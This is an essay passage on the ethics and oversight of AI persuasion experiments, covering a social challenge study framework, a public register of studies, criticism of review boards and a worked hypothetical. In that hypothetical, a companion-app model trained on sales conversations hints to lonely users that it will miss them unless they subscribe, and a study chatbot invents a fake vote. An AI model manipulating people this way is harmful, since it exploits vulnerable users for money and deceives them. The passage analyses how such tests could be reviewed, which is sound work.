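In a medical challenge study, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) argues that some research on online behaviour has the same structure. It defines a social challenge study as one that deliberately exposes people or communities to a risk, such as deception or loss of privacy, to learn something. An experiment with a manipulative chatbot fits this definition.

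Medical researchers use the lowest dose that will give a result, screen their volunteers and have treatment ready. Sen and colleagues want social researchers to take similar care by limiting how often, how intensely and for how long people see harmful material. Under their proposal, researchers would also explain why a simulation or a smaller study would not have been enough, debrief participants, and contact them again later to look for lasting harm. Researchers who can't ask individuals for consent would ask the community, for example through a forum's moderators. The proposal also asks researchers to consider third parties, because a participant who leaves with a false belief may pass it on to friends.

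Even a very small exposure can affect what people believe. Sen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Clifford and Sullivan, who asked people 18 questions about conspiracy theories and followed them for weeks. Answering the questions increased belief in conspiracy theories by 3%. The increase occurred mainly when people could only agree or disagree with each theory, and mostly disappeared when the question let them choose another explanation.

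Under this framework, Google DeepMind's manipulation study would have needed screening before the conversation and a later follow-up. The Reddit experiment would have needed the moderators' permission, and would probably not have happened.

Sen and colleagues accept that online exposure is less predictable than infection in a clinic, and that nobody has yet defined a "healthy" participant for this kind of research. They argue that the comparison between the two requires only that anyone who deliberately exposes people to harm justify the exposure, limit it and watch its effects. Critics could object that guilt can't be measured in units as a dose of virus can, but persuasion researchers can still meet these requirements because they control the number of messages and the tactics.

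No company has to follow the framework, so it would be most useful as a checklist for a board that can refuse a study.

### A public record of studies and harms

Even with a good review board, outsiders cannot see how many experiments a company runs. Medicine has a partial solution in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database of privately and publicly funded studies, some of which are required by law to be registered. In October 2022, it listed more than 21,000 studies recruiting participants in the United States, according to GAO.

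A register of persuasion experiments could work in much the same way. Before the first conversation, a lab would enter the number of participants, what it planned to measure, and which board had approved the study. Afterwards, it would add the results and any harms. A company that now avoids criticism by publishing nothing, or that shelves an embarrassing result, would leave a visible record.

Reports of harm would supply data that research on people generally lacks. *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) quotes the bioethicist Christine Grady, who wrote in 2010 that the United States had no systematic data on research risks and no reliable count of participants. Both are needed to calculate how often studies hurt people.

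A public entry could spoil an experiment by revealing its deception. If the lab disclosed in the school-week study's entry that the chatbot would invent a vote, a participant could look up the entry and learn that the vote was fake. The lab could seal those details until it had finished collecting data, but show them to the board from the start.

Deciding what counts as harm is harder, but a lab could track complaints, requests for help and purchases that people later tried to reverse. These records would still miss harm to users who did not know they were in an experiment, so the lab would have to tell them, at least afterwards.

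### The case against review boards

Most of these proposals assume that review protects people, but some scholars doubt it. Schrag, a historian, has collected complaints about ethics committees for years. One committee told a researcher studying a computer games company to get written consent from about 250 workers and from the waitresses who brought pizza, though it eventually gave way. Another, chaired by an expert on how window tinting and defoggers affect drivers, blocked interviews with failed suicide bombers. In a survey of ethnographers, who study people by living or working among them, only 8% thought the changes their committee wanted would protect the people they studied, and 32% thought the changes would harm them.

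Boards also disagree with one another. Schrag cites a study in which the chairs of 18 committees received the same proposal and gave very different responses. Patel, Stevens and Puga found milder differences among 14 boards that handled the same healthcare study (*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 2013). Twelve boards used a faster procedure and two held a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. A company that can choose its board could take advantage of such differences.

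The evidence on delay is mixed. In the same healthcare study, researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, and the boards then took only 14 days to approve them. Pearce (2026) argues in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* that slow review of medical trials costs lives. Pearce cites one large study that took a median of 216 days from the first planning call to approval, and a reform that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to about 19. Min-Fu Tsan disputes that boards still delay trials, partly because many multi-site studies now go through a single board.

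A persuasion study run by one company should avoid most of the trouble with multiple sites. But a lab may release several models a year, and with a 63-day wait it could launch one before finding out how persuasive the model is. In that case, a delay meant to protect a few thousand participants would leave the model's users less safe.

Boards may also focus on the wrong things. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews at large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare the proposed research's risks with its benefits. A board that worked this way could correct the wording of a persuasion study's consent form without asking what the chatbot had been trained to do.

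Nobody has good evidence of how well boards protect participants. GAO found that the two federal agencies that oversee about 2,300 American boards had never assessed this. One of them aims to make only three or four routine inspections a year. Officials have since consulted experts on how to measure boards' effectiveness, but by December 2025 they had not adopted a new method. Schrag argues that ethics committees should not be credited with social science's good safety record, because serious harm was unlikely even without them.

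Some of Schrag's critics accept part of this argument. *Social science and ethics review* (2012) agrees that evidence of benefit is lacking, but *Response to Schrag* (2012) defends committees, arguing that they can improve ethical practice.

Schrag's argument is strongest for researchers who interview or observe people, and he acknowledges that the designers of the review system had experiments in mind. A persuasion experiment creates a risk that participants would not otherwise face, so it makes sense for someone other than the researchers to check it first. His criticism is still a good reason to keep review quick and limited. Schrag describes a proposal for standard templates that would automatically exempt low-risk studies. A lab could use one for truthful conversations with consenting adults on mild topics, which would leave reviewers more time for studies that involve deception or vulnerable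 participants.

### Would stricter review push experiments out of sight?

A company that has to review only the research it publishes can avoid review by not publishing. A product team could run the same experiment as an A/B test, and the users would have less protection than the research team's participants. Meyer warned that public outrage can lead companies to run tests in secret, and strict review can have the same effect.

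The worry is plausible, but it is inferred from companies' incentives, and outsiders can't count unpublished tests. The public learned about the Facebook and OkCupid experiments only because the people who ran them wrote about them.

The duty of review should depend on what a company does to people, whether or not it plans to publish the results. Calo's boards would work this way, and so would the DETOUR Act within its narrow definition. An internal committee could require the same short application from research and product teams whenever a test uses deception, selects people because they are vulnerable, or involves a model trained to persuade. Routine design tests would stay exempt.

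### Selling subscriptions to lonely users

A hypothetical company has a companion app with 30 million monthly users and wants more of them to pay $20 a month. It uses software to find users who seem lonely, and trains a model on past conversations that ended in a sale. The model learns to hint that it will miss users who stay on the free plan. The company plans to give this model to 1,000 users flagged as lonely for two weeks, leave another 1,000 with the ordinary version, and compare sales. It does not plan to publish the results, and its terms of service mention product testing.

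| Arrangement | What would probably happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal committee that sees only research for publication | The product team never submits the test | Missed |
| Internal committee that can inspect every experiment | The outside members find the test and refuse it, because it exploits lonely people for money without their consent | Stopped |
| Commercial review board | The company has no reason to pay for a review; if it did, the board would require consent and might exclude people in distress | Missed, or changed |
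| Consumer subject review board | The test isn't clearly meant to benefit users, so employees examine it closely | Changed, or stopped if they are brave |
| DETOUR Act, if it had passed | The app has too few users to be covered | Missed |
| Social challenge framework | Screening would exclude the people the company most wants to test | Stopped, but only if someone enforces the framework |
| Public register with harm reports | The company has to describe the test and report complaints and refunds | Allowed, but visible |

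If the app had more than 100 million users, the DETOUR Act might apply, but the company could argue that it had designed the test to sell subscriptions, not to alter anyone's emotions. The FTC could reply that the model sells subscriptions by making people afraid of losing a companion. If that argument succeeded, the company would need every participant's express consent and its board's approval.

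Employees on a consumer subject review board might look for a compromise, such as testing the model on randomly chosen users instead of lonely ones. This would reduce the harm but not eliminate it, because a random sample would still include lonely people whom the model could exploit.

A safety team could have a better reason to run a similar experiment, because it may need to know whether a model can exploit loneliness before the company releases it. Under the social challenge framework, the team could recruit adults who had agreed to talk to a chatbot that might try to influence them, exclude anyone in distress, and use an imaginary subscription. It would keep the conversations as short as possible and contact participants again a month later. A board could reasonably approve that version, as long as the sales team could not use the model afterwards.

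Most of these arrangements would apply only when the company wanted to test the model on people, after it had already trained the model. A review like Stanford's Ethics and Society Review could take place earlier if the company required it before granting computing time.

If a board refused the test, the company could still release the model to all 30 million users without it. There would then be no experiment to review, so protection would have to come from product rules. The FTC might treat the sales method as unfair. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would target manipulative interfaces and addictive design. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope and have yet to assess how well it would protect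 people who deal with AI agents.
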